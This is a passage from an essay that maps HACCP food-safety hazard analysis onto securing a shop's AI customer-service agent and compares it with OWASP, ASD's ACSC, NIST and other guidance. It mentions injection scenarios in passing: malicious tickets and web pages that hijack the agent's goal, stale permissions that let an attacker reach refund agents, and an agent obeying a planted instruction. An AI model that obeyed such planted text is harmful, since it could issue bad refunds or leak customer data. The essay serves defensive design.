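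The plan also causes delays. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* warns that a filter as powerful as the main model makes every prompt slower and uses more tokens. The shop's readers similarly add one model call for each ticket and another for each web page. A few extra seconds hardly matter in email, and neither does the one-hour hold on a refund. The longest wait is for a customer whose ticket goes to an employee just after the office closes at 6 pm on Friday. If the office reopens at 9 am on Monday, that customer waits 63 hours.

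### What security guidance already offers

A builder could have arrived at much of this design without knowing about HACCP. The readers and gates come from security research, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include a customer-service chatbot among their ten case studies. NVISO (2026), a security consultancy, also organises its advice by checkpoints along the path of the data, starting where requests arrive, and calls input filters "a cheap layer, not a solution".

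The best-known list of agent risks comes from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect most of its ten entries to real incidents or demonstrations, such as EchoLeak for "agent goal hijack". The malicious ticket and the web page both belong under that heading. The stale order record doesn't clearly fit any entry, although "cascading failures", in which false signals spread through automated systems, comes close. The list doesn't cover the convincing lie, since its entry on trust is about agents that mislead people. This omission is reasonable for a list of security risks, but a shop that used only this list might never think to check the payment balance twice.

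The list still helps find gaps in the plan. Its entry on trust suggests a hazard that the three examples miss. If the main model summarised difficult tickets for employees, one of them could approve a bad refund because of a confident but wrong summary. Employees should therefore work from the original ticket and the order record.

Government guidance is much broader. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. One of its scenarios resembles the shop's situation. An organisation that uses an agent to sort support tickets adds another company's scheduling component and gives it broad access. The system checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over the component can keep using old approvals and then reach the agents that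 handle billing and refunds. The guidance warns against stale "allow" decisions and recommends verifying authorisation for each request. It also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

Much of the HACCP vocabulary has an equivalent in this guidance.

| HACCP term | Nearest existing term |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Threat modelling |
| Critical control point | Checkpoint, guardrail or "human control point" |
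| Prerequisite programme | "Cyber security prerequisites", the heading of an appendix in ASD's ACSC guidance |
| Monitoring | Logging and runtime monitoring |
| Corrective action | Incident response and rollback |
| Verification | Red teaming (attacking one's own system) and audits |

The most useful thing HACCP adds is a requirement to prioritize. The ACSC guidance recommends more than 100 practices, many of them sensible, and a shop with one developer can't do them all equally well. The control-point plan lists three places where failure is unacceptable and treats the remaining recommendations as general good practice.

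*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, similarly sorts controls into three levels, the first of which organisations must adopt. However, it attaches controls to a general register of risks, while HACCP attaches them to steps in a particular process. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support, which is how formula companies overlooked *C. botulinum*. They use "hazard" for the resulting harm, such as a data breach, rather than for the thing in the input that causes it, which could confuse anyone combining the two methods.

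HACCP also requires setting a limit for each critical control and deciding in advance what to do with the items affected by a failure. Google's *Controls* lists measures such as input validation and agent permissions and maps each one to the risks it addresses, but sets no limits and has only one general entry for incident response. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI) is more specific about recovery, which includes validating the monitors and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. But its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover an agent that obeyed a planted instruction. Under the HACCP plan, the shop has already decided to review every refund since the last passed test if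 one refund exceeds the limit.

The existing guidance is stronger on subjects the HACCP form barely covers, such as how agents prove their identity to one another and how to vet other companies' software. ASD's ACSC also recommends STPA for analysing the system as a whole.

Its advice on where to use agents is also stricter, recommending them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, whereas HACCP allows a dangerous ingredient if a later step controls it. The shop could argue that a $50 ceiling and access to one order at a time make the work low-risk, but customers' names and addresses are still sensitive. A shop that followed the advice strictly might let the agent answer questions about kettles and leave the order database to its staff.
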